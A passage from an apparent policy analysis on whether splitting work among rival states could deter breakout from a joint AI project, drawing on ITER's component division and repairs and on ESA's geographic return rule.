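Klein and colleagues describe one business that came close to interlocking. The ice-cream chain Tastee-Freeze required its franchisees to buy all their equipment except the last piece, a patented feeder, which it rented to them for a dollar a month. A franchisee that lost its contract lost the feeder, and the rest of its equipment was then worth much less. A very cheap part can thus secure an expensive investment, provided nobody else can supply it. But the arrangement also exposed the franchisees, because the company could cancel every contract once the chain was complete. Klein and colleagues argue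 that the damage to its brand would be some restraint. A state about to gain a decisive advantage might care less about its reputation.

Fear of extortion also makes members harder to monitor. Klein and colleagues point out that a publisher worried about its printer will pay for standby facilities and larger stocks. Cautious members of a joint project would do the same, and an inspector would struggle to tell them from members preparing to leave. Members could agree to limit stocks rather than ban them. Six months of spare parts would help a member get through a sudden stoppage but give a defector only a small start on a three-year rebuild.

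### Weaponised interdependence

Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponized Interdependence*, object more broadly to the idea that dependence keeps the peace. The networks that carry money, information and goods between countries tend to grow around a few hubs, because businesses gain by joining the system that others already use. A state with authority over a hub can watch what passes through it (the "panopticon effect") or cut others off (the "chokepoint effect"). For example, banks arrange international payments through a messaging service called SWIFT, which the United States and its allies can use, when they agree, both to gather intelligence and to exclude an adversary.

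Giving each member of an AI project its own chokepoint could therefore let members harm one another. A member might cut off supplies because of a tariff or a war elsewhere, or use equipment it had built to spy on its partners.

Farrell and Newman also think states will find it hard to weaponise a network without a lopsided structure, such as the oil market, where no single point controls the flow. This example is less reassuring for a joint AI project, because oil buyers are safe when they can choose among many sellers, and interlocking deliberately removes that choice. The project would instead need a balance in which each side can hurt the other, which the United States and China have recently tested.

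When Washington restricted exports of advanced chips in December 2024, Beijing immediately banned exports of several metals to the United States, according to Liu (2025), in *China's Long Economic War*. After American tariff threats in April 2025, China imposed controls on seven rare-earth minerals used in weapons and clean energy. Trump and Xi then agreed to a one-year truce in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October, and Washington now treats its chip controls as negotiable, according to Brookings' *Three potential pathways for US China relations under Trump*. The truce suspended China's broader rare-earth controls and an expansion of American restrictions, according to Asia Society's *Can the United States and China Find a New Equilibrium on Trade*.

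The U.S.-China truce is fair evidence that rivals can become cautious when each holds a chokepoint over the other, but that caution can also let violations go unpunished. The Trump administration held back from answering Chinese cyberespionage with new export controls or sanctions because it feared upsetting the truce, according to Just Security's *U.S.-China Competition Accelerates Across the Tech Stack* (2026). Members of an interlocked AI project might likewise ignore a partner's copying of code, since punishing it could stop the whole project. Small thefts could then add up to enough for the partner to break away.

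Using a chokepoint also tends to weaken it. Farrell and Newman describe how Washington's decision to cut off the Chinese telecoms company ZTE from its suppliers seems to have made Beijing rethink its reliance on foreign chips. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *U.S. China Economics and Trade Relations Year in Review* (2025) reports that Chinese companies have since made notable progress in key technologies despite U.S. export controls. In an AI project, a member that had once lost its supplies in a dispute would probably start replacing them at once, even if its partners soon restored them. The members would do best to cut off supplies only in response to an actual breakout, and to agree beforehand on what counts as one.

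A government must also have the legal power to carry out the threat. Farrell and Newman found that the United States could collect intelligence from the internet but had no institutions for ordering its internet companies to shut other countries out. The European Union had too little central authority over finance to control SWIFT by itself, even though SWIFT is based in Belgium. If private firms make a member's part, the member's threat to withhold it is believable only if its government can order those firms to stop supplying it.

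### How long members expect the project to last

The political scientist Dale Copeland argues that trade restrains states only while they expect it to continue. Liberal theorists hold that trade makes war too expensive, while realists say that a dependent state is vulnerable and may fight to escape that position, as the review essay *Trade Expectations and Great Power Conflict* explains. In *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015), Copeland concluded that each side is right some of the time. A state that expects to go on buying what it needs has a reason to keep the peace, but one that expects to be cut off may prefer to fight while it is still strong.

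Copeland's leading example is Japan, which depended on American oil. In McAllister, Fordham and colleagues' *Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 11* (2016), a set of reviews with Copeland's response, he says that Japan tried three rounds of diplomacy to have the sanctions of 1941 relaxed, and moved decisively towards war only in late November, when it was clear that President Roosevelt would not give way. Copeland thinks Roosevelt refused largely because Japan would have used the oil to attack the Soviet Union, which Roosevelt needed to hold off Hitler. If so, the United States withheld oil largely because of Japan's plans for a third country, and no promise about trade alone could have settled the dispute.

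Copeland examined 40 periods of great-power crisis and war between 1790 and 1991 and found support for his theory in most of those where it could apply. Benjamin Fordham, one of the reviewers, objects that he studied only periods that ended in conflict, leaving out cases such as Britain and the United States after 1896, where trade may have helped to keep the peace. Fordham also thinks that Copeland covers some of the cases too briefly to support a conclusion. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, add that Copeland does not explain what makes states expect trade to continue or stop. These are good reasons to doubt that his theory explains most wars, but it is hard to dispute the narrower claim that a state will not hold back for the sake of supplies it expects to lose.

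The payoff model values cooperation at 1, as if it were certain to last, but a member must allow for being deserted. A deserted member races from behind, and Aarne and Petrie put its payoff at $U(W) \times (1 - P(\text{doom})) \times (1 - P(W \mid D))$. In the divided project without waste, this comes to 0.54, compared with 0.81 for leaving first and 1 for lasting cooperation. Staying is then the better choice if the member thinks its partner is at least 59% likely to stay. In the undivided project where the first defector has a 70% chance of winning, the threshold is 91%.

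Interlocking may therefore help most by making desertion less ruinous, so that members can cooperate with less trust. Waste reduces this benefit. If dividing the project wastes a tenth of its value, the confidence a member needs in its partner rises from 59% to 75%. Interlocking also fails Katzke and Futerman's strict standard for a commitment device, which would make cooperation the best choice even if the other side defected, because a member that expects its partner to leave should still leave first.

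Short agreements make that expectation more likely. The Busan truce was to last one year, and while Chinese companies still needed some American chips, Beijing was working to replace them with Chinese ones, according to Asia Society. A joint project that came up for renewal every year would give its members the same reason to learn to do without one another.

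## What did ITER's division of work achieve and cost?

The seven members of ITER committed themselves for 35 years, so none has had to plan for annual renewals. They signed their treaty in November 2006 and are building a tokamak, a machine in which magnets hold a ring of extremely hot gas while atomic nuclei fuse and release energy. It should produce 500 megawatts of fusion power from 50 megawatts of heating. China, Russia and the United States each make parts of the machine at home, so ITER is a useful trial of dividing work among rivals.

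### Paying in parts

Europe, as host, pays 45.46% of the construction cost and the other six members pay 9.09% each, according to ITER's financial report for 2023. Members provide about nine-tenths of this in kind, as finished components and buildings, based on figures on ITER's manufacturing page, though workshop slides (ITER, 2015) put the share at 84%. Each member's domestic agency signs an arrangement with the central ITER Organization for each part it supplies, then hires firms to make it. The ITER Organization specifies the parts and assembles the machine.

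The members also split many individual components. Europe and South Korea share the main chamber, the United States and Japan share the central magnet, and six of the seven members make magnets of some kind. According to the manufacturing page, this is meant to give every member industrial experience in key fusion technologies and prepare it to build a demonstration reactor at home. Interlocking would need nearly the opposite, a single maker for each essential part.

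Wages and currencies differ too much for the members to compare bills, so they value contributions in a shared unit, the ITER Unit of Account. One unit was worth $1,000 in January 1989, or about €1,700 in 2014. The members agreed at the start how many units each part was worth. If a part is credited at 50,000 units, or about €85 million in 2014 prices, the member that supplies it earns that credit whether its firms charge €40 million or €200 million. According to the 2015 slides, the real cost may be several times the credited value. Members do not report what they spend.

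This system makes each member pay for its own overruns, so no member can pass inflated costs on to its partners. It also gives members a reason to resist design improvements, because a change can raise a member's costs without raising its credit.

A further drawback is that nobody can tell how much the division added to the price. Physics Today's *ITER appears unstoppable despite recent setbacks* (2023) gives three estimates of the total, but none compares the divided project with an undivided one. ITER's director-general estimated $25 billion in 2017, for the period to 2035. The European Union's estimate of its own share implied about €41 billion if Europe did all the work. The US Department of Energy estimated in 2018 that the whole project would cost $65 billion in the United States, including a large allowance for risk but excluding running costs. The three figures differ mostly in wages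 and allowances for risk.

### Leaving under the treaty

The *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2006) has let any member except the host give notice of withdrawal since October 2017, ten years after the treaty took effect. Withdrawal takes effect at the end of the following financial year, so a member that gave notice in December 2026 would be out at the end of 2027. It would still owe its whole contribution to construction and, if the reactor was already running when it left, its share of the cost of dismantling it.

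Article 26 works well as a commitment device against a member that is tired of paying. Such a member would save little by leaving during construction, and would lose its vote and its part in the experiments. The clause also reassures the other members that they will not have to cover a departing member's share of the cost. It would do far less against a member that expected to gain a decisive advantage by going alone, because a debt of a few billion dollars would hardly deter such a government.

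Collecting the debt could also be difficult. Under Article 25, members settle disputes by consultation, then mediation, and go to arbitration only if the parties agree to it. The treaty has no article on expelling a member. Members that lose patience have therefore tended to pay late or threaten to pay less. Physics Today's *Turmoil at ITER continues* (2014) reported that the American senator Dianne Feinstein threatened in 2014 to delete the $150 million that the government had requested for ITER. The treaty did not allow the United States to give notice of withdrawal for another three years. In 2016 the Department of Energy had to report to Congress on whether to stay in ITER. The United States stayed, and by 2023 both it and India had paid their arrears. ITER (2026) reported that senior representatives of all seven members, including Russia despite its war in Ukraine, attended the June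 2026 meeting of the ITER Council, the governing body.

ITER has kept all seven members for 19 years, but the treaty may not be the reason, because none of them had much to gain by leaving. Robert Hirsch, a former head of the American fusion programme, told Physics Today in 2023 that ITER should never have happened and that people could not now walk away from it. This describes sunk cost, which would restrain members less if leaving offered a large gain.

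ITER also shows how power shifts towards the host as a project nears completion. The members ship their components to France, although the components fit no other machine and Williamson advised keeping specialised assets at home. A member could once have threatened to hold back a magnet, but the last of the large components has now arrived, and the members outside Europe can withhold only money, staff, spare parts and smaller systems. The treaty forbids the host to withdraw, but the host would not need to withdraw to seize the machine. Nobody has much reason to seize an experimental reactor whose results the members have agreed to publish, but the host of a data centre holding a decisive AI model could have a much stronger motive.

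### Licences, know-how and national reactors

An annex to the treaty sets out what members must share. It treats an invention made for ITER differently from one that a firm already had, and it protects trade secrets more than patents.

| What a member puts into its part | What the other members receive |
|---|---|
| Inventions made during the ITER work | A free and irrevocable licence for publicly funded fusion research, and a commercial licence on terms as good as any other customer's |
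| Patents and designs from before or outside ITER | A free licence for public research, if ITER needs them to build, run or repair the machine |
| Trade secrets from before or outside ITER | Use by the ITER Organization for its own machine only. The supplier must make its best efforts to license the secret to members or sell them the same item |

All these licences remain valid after a member withdraws, which is the worst term in the treaty for deterring breakout. A country could leave and keep using its partners' ITER inventions in its own public research for free. The equivalent in an AI project would be a rule that let a departing member keep the training code.

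Several things limit the damage. The annex covers know-how only if someone has written it down, so a welder's skill stays in the welder's factory unless people choose to pass it on. Suppliers can keep their trade secrets and have only to try to make them available at a price. Under Article 20, the treaty does not oblige a member to transfer equipment or technology against its own export controls. Paying for ITER can also leave a member with too little money for its fusion programme at home. The American contribution took about 40% of the country's fusion budget in 2014, according to *Fusion Energy* (2014), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress.

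Even so, members have continued to expand their national programmes. In November 2026 France's research minister announced a ten-year national fusion strategy during a visit to the ITER site, World Nuclear News reported in *France launches roadmap for fusion energy development* (2026). China has gone furthest. Its EAST tokamak in Hefei began running in 2006, and in 2025 engineers there began assembling a successor called BEST, which they planned to finish in 2027. BEST is much smaller than ITER, but its designers want it to burn deuterium and tritium, the two forms of hydrogen that fuse most readily. If they succeed roughly on schedule, China will burn this fuel about a decade before ITER does. The Chinese institute behind both machines also made parts of ITER's magnet system, including a large ring-shaped coil that Europe was responsible for supplying.

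This is weaker evidence than it looks that ITER equips its members to go alone, because China already knew how to build superconducting tokamaks. Its EAST reactor was running when it signed the treaty. Work for ITER probably gave Chinese firms practice at a larger scale and to stricter standards, which would have sped up BEST rather than made it possible. China also kept paying for ITER while it built a rival, and could do so openly because the treaty didn't forbid national reactors.

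The treaty thus requires members to pay for the joint machine while helping them to compete with it. That suits a research project whose members want fusion power to spread, but it is little help in judging whether divided work would restrain a member that had promised not to build alone. A joint AI project would need the opposite licence terms, with a member losing its rights when it left.

### The vacuum vessel

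The drawbacks of dividing the work are clearest in the vacuum vessel, the steel chamber that will hold the hot gas and serve as the first barrier against a radioactive leak. It consists of nine wedge-shaped sectors, each more than 14 metres tall and weighing 440 tonnes, according to World Nuclear News' *Europe delivers final ITER vacuum vessel sector* (2026). Europe was originally to make seven and South Korea two, but in 2016 South Korea agreed to make two of Europe's. South Korea delivered its first sector in 2020 and its fourth in November 2024. Europe's fifth and last reached the site by early October 2026, 16 years after manufacturing began.

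The transfer of two sectors from Europe to South Korea gives some idea of how long a country might need to replace heavy components made by another. South Korea was already making the same part to the same drawings, yet it delivered the last sector eight years after taking on the extra work. A government in a hurry might be faster, since some of that time went on South Korea's original two sectors and on repairs, but a country that had never made the part would probably take longer.

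Each sector is made by welding four segments together, and welding distorts steel. In the first three sectors to arrive, all from South Korea, the edges where one sector joins the next had moved further than the specification allowed. ITER had planned to weld those edges with automatic machines that need an almost exact fit. Noh, Rodilla Hoyo and colleagues explain in *Recovery of ITER Sector Modules from Critical Issues* that the machines could not weld such uneven edges, and that in places the welding and drilling tools would have struck the vessel. According to Physics Today, engineers had known of the misalignment since 2020 and at first planned to correct it after installation. In May 2022 they lowered the first module, a sector fitted with its magnets, into the assembly pit.

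A second fault then changed the plan. Silver-plated panels between the vessel and the magnets help to keep the magnets cold, and about 23 kilometres of cooling pipe run across them. ITER's *Key components to be repaired* describes how chlorine residues from the plating process, trapped beside the welds, had caused cracks up to 2.2 millimetres deep, enough to go through the pipe wall. By September 2022 tests had found corrosion well beyond the panels that had leaked. ITER stopped assembling modules and decided to lift out the installed one, take it apart and repair both faults. Noh and colleagues, engineers at ITER, write that the team expected a delay of about three years.

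Welders repaired the edges by filling the hollows with new metal, and machines cut down the high places. Nuclear Engineering International's *ITER repairs are underway* gave an early estimate of 73 kilograms of metal for sector 6, 100 for sector 7 and 400 for sector 8. ITER's *Where are we at?* later estimated that the hollows in sectors 6 and 7 would hold about 24 kilograms each. Welders would lay down about 75 kilograms on sector 6, and the excess would be machined away. The estimate for sector 8 remained about 400 kilograms, less than a thousandth of the sector's weight.

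The repairs involved little metal but took years because of inspection, machining and limited space. Inspectors had to examine all the new metal with X-rays or ultrasound, because the vessel is a nuclear safety barrier. The 440-tonne sectors could not go back to a factory, so engineers designed portable milling machines that clamp onto them. The assembly hall had room to repair only two sectors at once, so sector 8 went to another building, where it lay on its side and workers could reach only half of it. In March 2025 a crane lifted it above the assembly pit and turned it around, and repairs continued for about six more months. The detour lasted 20 months in all, according to ITER's *A component's odyssey*.

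Some of the cooling panels corroded further on the way to the repair firm, after customs officers had inspected them and they had stood in the damp air of a port. ITER then gave up the silver plating because polished steel turned out to work nearly as well.

Module assembly was stopped throughout 2023, and that year the members paid the central organisation €541 million in cash. Much of that went on work that had not stopped, but a year's delay can still be expensive for every member, whichever of them made the faulty part. Assembly resumed in September 2024, and the first two repaired modules went into the pit in April and June 2025.

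The misfit came from the welding, not from the split between South Korea and Europe. *Where are we at?* explains that manufacturers used the same welding techniques for all nine sectors, so all nine were distorted to some degree, including Europe's. A single manufacturer would have met the same problem, but it might have solved it on the first sector and applied the solution to the next eight, whereas two production lines met it in parallel. But the second line also helped. Europe's sectors were still in their factories when the fault was found, so workers could correct them there, and the head of Europe's domestic agency credits lessons from South Korea's work.

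### The 2016 and 2024 plans

ITER has replaced its schedule several times, and the cost figures that go with each plan cover different things.

| Plan | Schedule | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | Running by 2016 | About €5 billion |
| 2016 | First plasma in December 2025, tritium fuel in 2035 | At best €4.6 billion for the central organisation alone |
| 2024 | Deuterium fusion in 2035, tritium fuel in 2039 | About €5 billion more |

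According to GAO, the members calculated the original sum, about $5 billion in 2002 prices, to decide their relative shares, so it was never a proper forecast. ITER later suggested a cost of about €13 billion if Europe did all the manufacturing. The €4.6 billion in the 2016 plan left out the members' own components, which made up more than 80% of the total cost, as Physics Today pointed out at the time. Pietro Barabaschi, the director-general since 2022, cited the extra €5 billion when he presented the new plan in July 2024.

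Barabaschi's plan delays ITER's use of deuterium-tritium fuel, which it needs for its main fusion goals, by four years compared with the 2016 plan, from 2035 to 2039. The ten-year gap between the plans' starting dates, 2025 and 2035, overstates the delay because the plans begin with different stages. The 2016 plan called for a brief first plasma in an incomplete machine, then a two-year pause to fit more equipment. Barabaschi's plan drops that stage and begins with research in a more complete machine.

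Since then the project has kept to its timetable. ITER (2025) reported that work in 2024 and 2025 was somewhat ahead of schedule and cheaper than planned. In July 2026 the sixth of nine modules went into the pit almost six months early (World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026)). The seventh followed on 25 and 26 November, and ITER expects to install the last two by the middle of 2027 (Xinhua's *세계 최대 '인공태양' 건설 '착착'...내년 2분기 토카막 모듈 설치 완료 예정* (2026)). This is a good sign but not a vindication, because a plan that ITER drew up only two years ago ought to be easier to keep than one from 2016.

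### How much of the delay came from dividing the work

The clearest criticism of the division itself came in 2013, from the management review that the treaty requires every two years. The review team, led by William Madia, a former director of two American national laboratories, wrote that the project was "in a malaise and could drift out of control". It called ITER's leadership weak and found that the central staff did not see their own success as depending on that of the domestic agencies, although they would have to assemble what the agencies sent. It recommended fewer senior managers, less bureaucracy and a realistic schedule. An Indian team had raised many of the same points in 2011. In February 2014 the Council responded to all the recommendations with reforms covering both the central organisation and the domestic agencies.

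Some of these failings could happen in any large project, but several came from the need to satisfy seven governments. Japan got to name the first director-general as consolation for losing the site to Europe, and the partners then let it name the second too. The second, Osamu Motojima, said he had sometimes been unable to appoint the best candidate regardless of nationality. Robert Iotti, who chaired the Council, replied that Motojima had that power but was not always willing to resist political pressure. The treaty asks the organisation to spread posts among members according to what they pay, and it requires the Council to agree unanimously on the total budget and on how members share the cost.

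The same need to coordinate also hurt the schedule. GAO found in 2014 that the United States could not set a cost and completion date for its own components because they depended on an unreliable international schedule. Feinstein objected to paying for a project without a schedule, and the head of the American project office warned that the smaller funding request for the next year would cause further delay. One member's doubts about the timetable helped to make it worse for the six others, although a single government can do as much damage by cutting funds for its own project.

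Physics Today's *Further delays at ITER are certain, but their duration isn't clear* reports that in 2022 an official of the European Commission blamed a delay of at least 17 months on trouble making one-of-a-kind components and on several members falling short in their contributions. That estimate left out any further delay from the nuclear regulator, and it came months before ITER stopped assembly over the faulty parts. The official's explanation is probably the best evidence that the division of work was still slowing the project at that stage, though the official did not say how many of the 17 months each cause accounted for.

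A single builder would have faced many of the other problems too. America's expected bill rose from $1.122 billion to $3.915 billion by 2014, according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP), partly because estimates improved as engineers finished the designs. Distorted welds and trapped chlorine are ordinary hazards of making large components for the first time. The pandemic held up factories everywhere. In February 2022 the French nuclear regulator ordered a halt to assembly because it doubted the radiation shielding and the vessel's welds, and feared that extra concrete would make the reactor too heavy for its earthquake-resistant foundations. Any tokamak of this size in France would have faced that regulator. The regulator's successor agreed in 2026 to exempt the vessel from French rules on pressure equipment, which ITER (2026) expects to save time and money.

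These causes of delay overlapped, so the months lost to each can't simply be added up. Faulty parts, for example, would have held up the vessel even if the regulator had not halted work on it. Judging by the reviews, dividing the work did the most harm in roughly the first eight years, when the project had no credible schedule and poor relations with its suppliers. First-of-a-kind engineering and regulation seem to account for most of the trouble after 2020.

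The recovery since 2024 fits that reading. The same seven members supply the same parts, so dividing the work this way need not make a project late. But Barabaschi has also reorganised the central staff, put engineering data under more central control and rewritten the assembly contracts with fixed scope and firm prices. The work has also shifted from making parts in separate countries to assembling them on one site under one management. An AI project that relied on a continuing supply from each member would not reach that easier stage, because it would always need more parts.

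## What does the European Space Agency's geographic return rule achieve and cost?

The European Space Agency (ESA) always has new rockets and satellites to build, so it has never reached the easier stage that ITER has now entered. Its members also contribute mainly money instead of components, and the agency spends most of it on contracts with their firms. The geographic return rule shares out these contracts in proportion to members' contributions.

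### The return coefficient

The rule comes from the agency's founding treaty, the *Convention on the Establishment of a European Space Agency* (Foreign and Commonwealth Office, 1981), which eleven countries signed in 1975. All members must pay for the mandatory activities, chiefly the science programme, according to their national income, though none pays more than a quarter of the total. Rockets, Earth observation and human spaceflight are optional programmes, and each member chooses which to join and pays according to its interest in them. According to ESA, mandatory activities make up about 20% of members' funding and optional programmes about 80%.

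An annex to the Convention defines the return coefficient:

$$\text{return coefficient} = \frac{\text{the country's share of the value of all contracts}}{\text{the country's share of all contributions}}$$

Ideally, every member's coefficient would be 1. ESA weights contracts by their technological interest, so a country whose firms mostly get construction work has not received its fair share.

In an invented example, members pay ESA €1,000 million, and it places contracts worth €800 million and spends the rest on its own staff and sites. One country pays €100 million, or 10%, and its firms win €72 million of work, or 9%. Its coefficient is 0.9, although only 72% of its money came back. If €24 million of that €72 million was for routine construction, which ESA counts at half its value, and all other contracts count in full, the country's work counts as €60 million out of €788 million and its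 coefficient drops to 0.76.

The Convention set a minimum of 0.8 for the first three years and lets members raise it but never set it below 0.8. If a formal review, held every three years, finds a country below the minimum, ESA's director general must propose ways to correct the shortfall within a year under the normal contracting rules. If that fails, the next proposals may override those rules. In the example, raising the country to 0.8 would require moving about €3 million of fully counted work to its firms from firms elsewhere. A minimum of 0.96 would require moving about €16 million.

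That higher minimum was in force in the 1990s. According to ESA's *Resolution on the European Space Agency's industrial policy* (1997), Sweden, Switzerland and Finland were all below 0.96 at the end of 1996. Sweden and Switzerland together were short by 33 million ECU, the currency unit that preceded the euro, and ministers made the countries with the largest surpluses cover the difference. ESA had kept a running total since 1972, so this was the shortfall after 25 years of contracts. Such a small sum over so long a period suggests that nationality strongly influenced who got the work. The ministers also decided to restart the count in 2000 so that old imbalances would not keep distorting new contracts.

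More recently, members' coefficients have been between 0.9 and 0.95 over five years, according to European Spaceflight's *ESA Director General Reaffirms Geo-Return Policy as “Fundamental”*. These figures must be guaranteed minimums or come from a different calculation, because members' coefficients can't all be below 1 under the Convention's formula, where a deficit for one country means a surplus for another.

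ESA also calculates the return separately for each programme, and a surplus in one does not make up for a deficit in another. Some invitations to bid are open only to firms from named countries. ESA audits companies to check where they do the work, since a firm could otherwise register an office in a country that is owed contracts and do the work elsewhere.

### Why governments keep paying

Geographic return makes it easier for a government to defend its contribution at home, because most of the money goes to local employers. A finance minister who might refuse to spend €100 million on a European satellite may agree if €72 million of it pays for skilled work at home. Governments therefore tend to fund the programmes in which their own industry is strong. Italy paid for 70% of the small Vega rocket, and its companies won the largest contracts, according to FlightGlobal's *Calls made for flexibility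 and reduced political interference in space contracts*. Spain is in effect running a national programme through ESA. It alone is paying for a €325 million group of Earth-observation projects, according to *Subscription to optional programmes at the CM25* (2025), ESA's official record of the latest pledges.

ESA's members pledge money about every three years. In Bremen in November 2025, they pledged €22.3 billion (ESA, 2025), 31% more than in 2022, or 17% more after inflation. Payload's *ESA Secures Record Funding Levels at 2025 Council of Ministers* reported that 24 of the 27 contributing countries increased their pledges. The countries below include the five largest contributors and Poland, whose pledge almost quadrupled.

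| Country | Pledge in 2022 (€ billion) | Pledge in 2025 (€ billion) | Change before inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 3.48 | 5.07 | +46% |
| France | 3.14 | 3.60 | +15% |
| Italy | 3.06 | 3.46 | +13% |
| Spain | 0.92 | 1.85 | +101% |
| United Kingdom | 1.88 | 1.71 | −9% |
| Poland | 0.19 | 0.73 | +277% |

After inflation, the French and Italian pledges barely rose, and the British one fell by almost a fifth.

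These figures are weak evidence for geographic return, because the rule also applied in 2022 and so can't explain why the total has jumped since. ESA's director general, Josef Aschbacher, linked the increase to a "challenging geopolitical situation", and in Bremen ESA received its first clear mandate to work on security and defence. The British figures suggest that a good return does not guarantee a larger pledge. The UK government's *ESA Evaluation Synthesis Report* reports that the UK Space Agency succeeded in winning British firms more ESA contracts, yet Britain's share of all pledges fell from 11.2% to 7.7%, according to European Spaceflight's *Exploration and the UK Emerge as the Biggest Losers of CM25*.

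The same article shows a drawback of letting members choose what to fund. Countries pledged just over €2.9 billion for human and robotic exploration, more than 20% below what ESA had asked for. They pledged €900 million, twice what ESA had expected, for the European Launcher Challenge, a contest to develop new commercial rockets. Five companies from Germany, France, Spain and Britain were competing, so several governments had a national candidate to back. In a joint AI project, members might likewise compete to pay for data centres on their own soil and underfund security or safety research.

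### Does the rule keep members from leaving?

The rule was meant to share out work fairly, and nothing in the Convention suggests that it was also meant to keep members from leaving. Still, all eleven countries that signed in 1975 are among today's 23 members, a better record than most joint projects have. (Russia, with which ESA stopped cooperating on the ExoMars mission, was an outside partner.) The members have stayed even though leaving is not very expensive. A member can give notice and leave at the end of the following year. It must then pay only its share of the contracts already authorised and compensate ESA for any property lost on its territory, whereas a member that leaves ITER owes its whole contribution to construction. A member can also pull out of an optional programme whose costs have risen by more than 20%. In both cases it keeps the rights it has already acquired.

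In some ways, the Convention is stricter than the ITER treaty. Members can vote by a two-thirds majority to expel a country that fails to meet its obligations, and a country that falls more than a year behind on its payments normally loses its vote. Any party to a dispute can also insist on binding arbitration. These rules are useful against a government that stops paying, but they would do little to stop one that wanted to leave.

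Geographic return is a poor deterrent because a government can replace the benefit as soon as it leaves. In the earlier example, the departing country would save €100 million a year, so it could give its firms the €72 million of work they used to get from ESA and still have €28 million left. Its companies might suffer while the government set up its own programme, and they would probably lobby against leaving, but the country as a whole would lose contracts it had been paying for anyway.

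A country that left ESA would mainly lose the shared rockets and satellites, which cost more than it could afford alone. That explains why small countries stay, and why even Germany, which provides 23% of the money, gains from having partners. That loss would not deter a country rich enough to run the whole programme itself. Members can also reduce their commitment without leaving. Germany, Italy and Britain together cut their payments to ESA's annual budget by €430 million in 2025, according to European Spaceflight's *Germany, Italy, and the UK Slash ESA Contributions by €430M*. Germany made the largest cut, from €1.17 billion to about €950 million, and then made a record pledge in November.

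### What the rule costs

Geographic return raises prices, though nobody seems to have a reliable figure for how much. Suppose a Belgian firm makes a good instrument for satellites, and Portugal has paid into a programme but won too little work. ESA can pay a Portuguese firm to develop a similar instrument. Europe has then paid for the design twice and has two production lines, each making half as many instruments as a single line would. The second line is a useful backup if the Belgian firm fails, but otherwise it is mostly an expense. Finding a Portuguese firm, checking that it can do the work and fitting it into the team also takes time.

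The best-known criticism came from Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, who argued in his 2024 report on Europe's competitiveness that the rigid allocation of contracts made the space industry less efficient and slower to adapt. Des Dorides, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026), in *Building a European Competitive Edge in Space*, similarly argue that a rule which once held the members together now limits competition and keeps the industry fragmented. They report that ESA takes about 33 weeks on average to process a contract, compared with 18 at NASA. But they do not say how much of the difference comes from geographic return, and NASA may be faster partly because it answers to only one government. Des Dorides used to run the European Union's own space agency, which would take over some of ESA's programmes under their proposals.

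Des Dorides and colleagues also found that Europe's share of the world market for building and launching spacecraft fell from 21% in 2008 to 15% in 2018 and 10% in 2023. Geographic return applied throughout, so it can't be the only reason for the decline. American reusable rockets and the thousands of satellites that SpaceX builds for itself probably matter more. The rule may still have made it harder for European companies to respond, since they could not freely move work to the cheapest plant.

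Companies make more specific complaints, which deserve some caution because the companies would profit from a change. Eurospace, the European space industry's trade association, objects in its *Manifesto for a new ESA profitability policy for space procurement activities* (2021) that lead contractors must pass on ever larger shares of the work while ESA calculates their profit only on what they do themselves, so they earn too little for managing their subcontractors. This could well be true, but paying them properly for management would solve the problem without changing geographic return. Advanced Television's *ESA contemplates major rule change* (2024) adds that lead contractors often have to choose subcontractors from a particular country and that people in the industry often blame this for delays.

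### Ariane 6

Critics of the rule most often cite Ariane 6, Europe's large rocket. It first flew in July 2024, four years late. Companies in 13 countries build it, with the main stage assembled in France and the upper stage in Germany. In 2023 the governments agreed to subsidise it by up to €340 million a year, because it couldn't otherwise compete with SpaceX on price.

Criticism of geographic return grew as the delays lengthened, according to European Spaceflight, but that is not evidence that the rule caused them. The pandemic and problems with the new launch pad and upper stage also delayed the rocket, and any manufacturer might have faced them. I am more confident that the rule raises the price of each rocket, because the manufacturer can't easily replace an expensive supplier in one country with a cheaper one in another. But much of the price gap with SpaceX exists because SpaceX reuses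 the first stage of its Falcon 9 and launches far more often, so it can spread its fixed costs over many more flights.

Ariane 6 might never have been built if France had received nearly all the work, because Germany and Italy would have had less reason to pay for it. The relevant comparison is therefore between a more expensive rocket with many contributors and a cheaper one that France would have had to pay for mostly by itself.

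### Abolish it or adjust it?

Draghi recommended removing geographic return. In his own 2024 report for the European Union, Enrico Letta, another former Italian prime minister, suggested only that ESA consider revising where the rule applied. France, long the agency's largest space power, has also regularly criticised the rule, according to de Selding's *ESA: GEO return is fundamental to us*.

Most other members support geographic return. In a resolution (ESA 2022), ministers praised it as a distinctive feature that had helped to build a world-class industry. Aschbacher called it "a very fundamental rule" after a council meeting in December 2024. Smaller members have the most to lose from abolishing it, because Europe's biggest space manufacturers are concentrated in a few large countries. If ESA chose only the best bid, a newer member might pay in for years before any of its firms could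 compete. Eurospace's *Towards an evolution of the ESA Geographical Return* accepts that reform has to protect these "emerging" members' investments, even though the companies Eurospace represents want simpler contracting.

The smaller members also have a veto. ESA is not part of the European Union, and its members can change the annex that contains the rule only by a unanimous vote. Slovenia, which joined ESA in January 2025, could block abolition as easily as Germany. That makes reform within the existing rule much more likely than the abolition Draghi proposed.

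A "Tiger Team" of officials, companies and ESA staff proposed in December 2024 to keep geographic return but calculate it for fewer separate categories and give programmes broader budgets within which money could move. ESA also planned to try "fair contribution" in the European Launcher Challenge. Normally, governments decide what they will pay and the agency then finds work for their firms. Under fair contribution, companies form whatever teams they like, ESA picks the winners, and governments adjust their payments to match the work their firms have won.

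The idea dates from the 1997 resolution, under which a country's firms would receive at least 80% of the work its initial pledge entitled them to. The country's payment would then match the work they actually won, up to 120% of the pledge. In the earlier example, a country that had pledged €100 million would pay €90 million if its firms won 9% of the work. If they won 13%, it would pay €120 million, and someone else would have to cover the remaining €10 million.

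Fair contribution is a good solution to the problem of choosing suppliers by nationality, but it makes budgets less predictable and charges a government more when its companies do well. The 1997 resolution recognised the budgeting problem. When ESA revived the idea, some industry officials doubted that governments would accept it, de Selding reported in *Placing new emphasis on competitiveness, ESA to relax GEO return rules*. The €900 million pledged in Bremen suggests that governments will at least put money into a programme run this way, though some may be hoping to fund the company they favour among the five.

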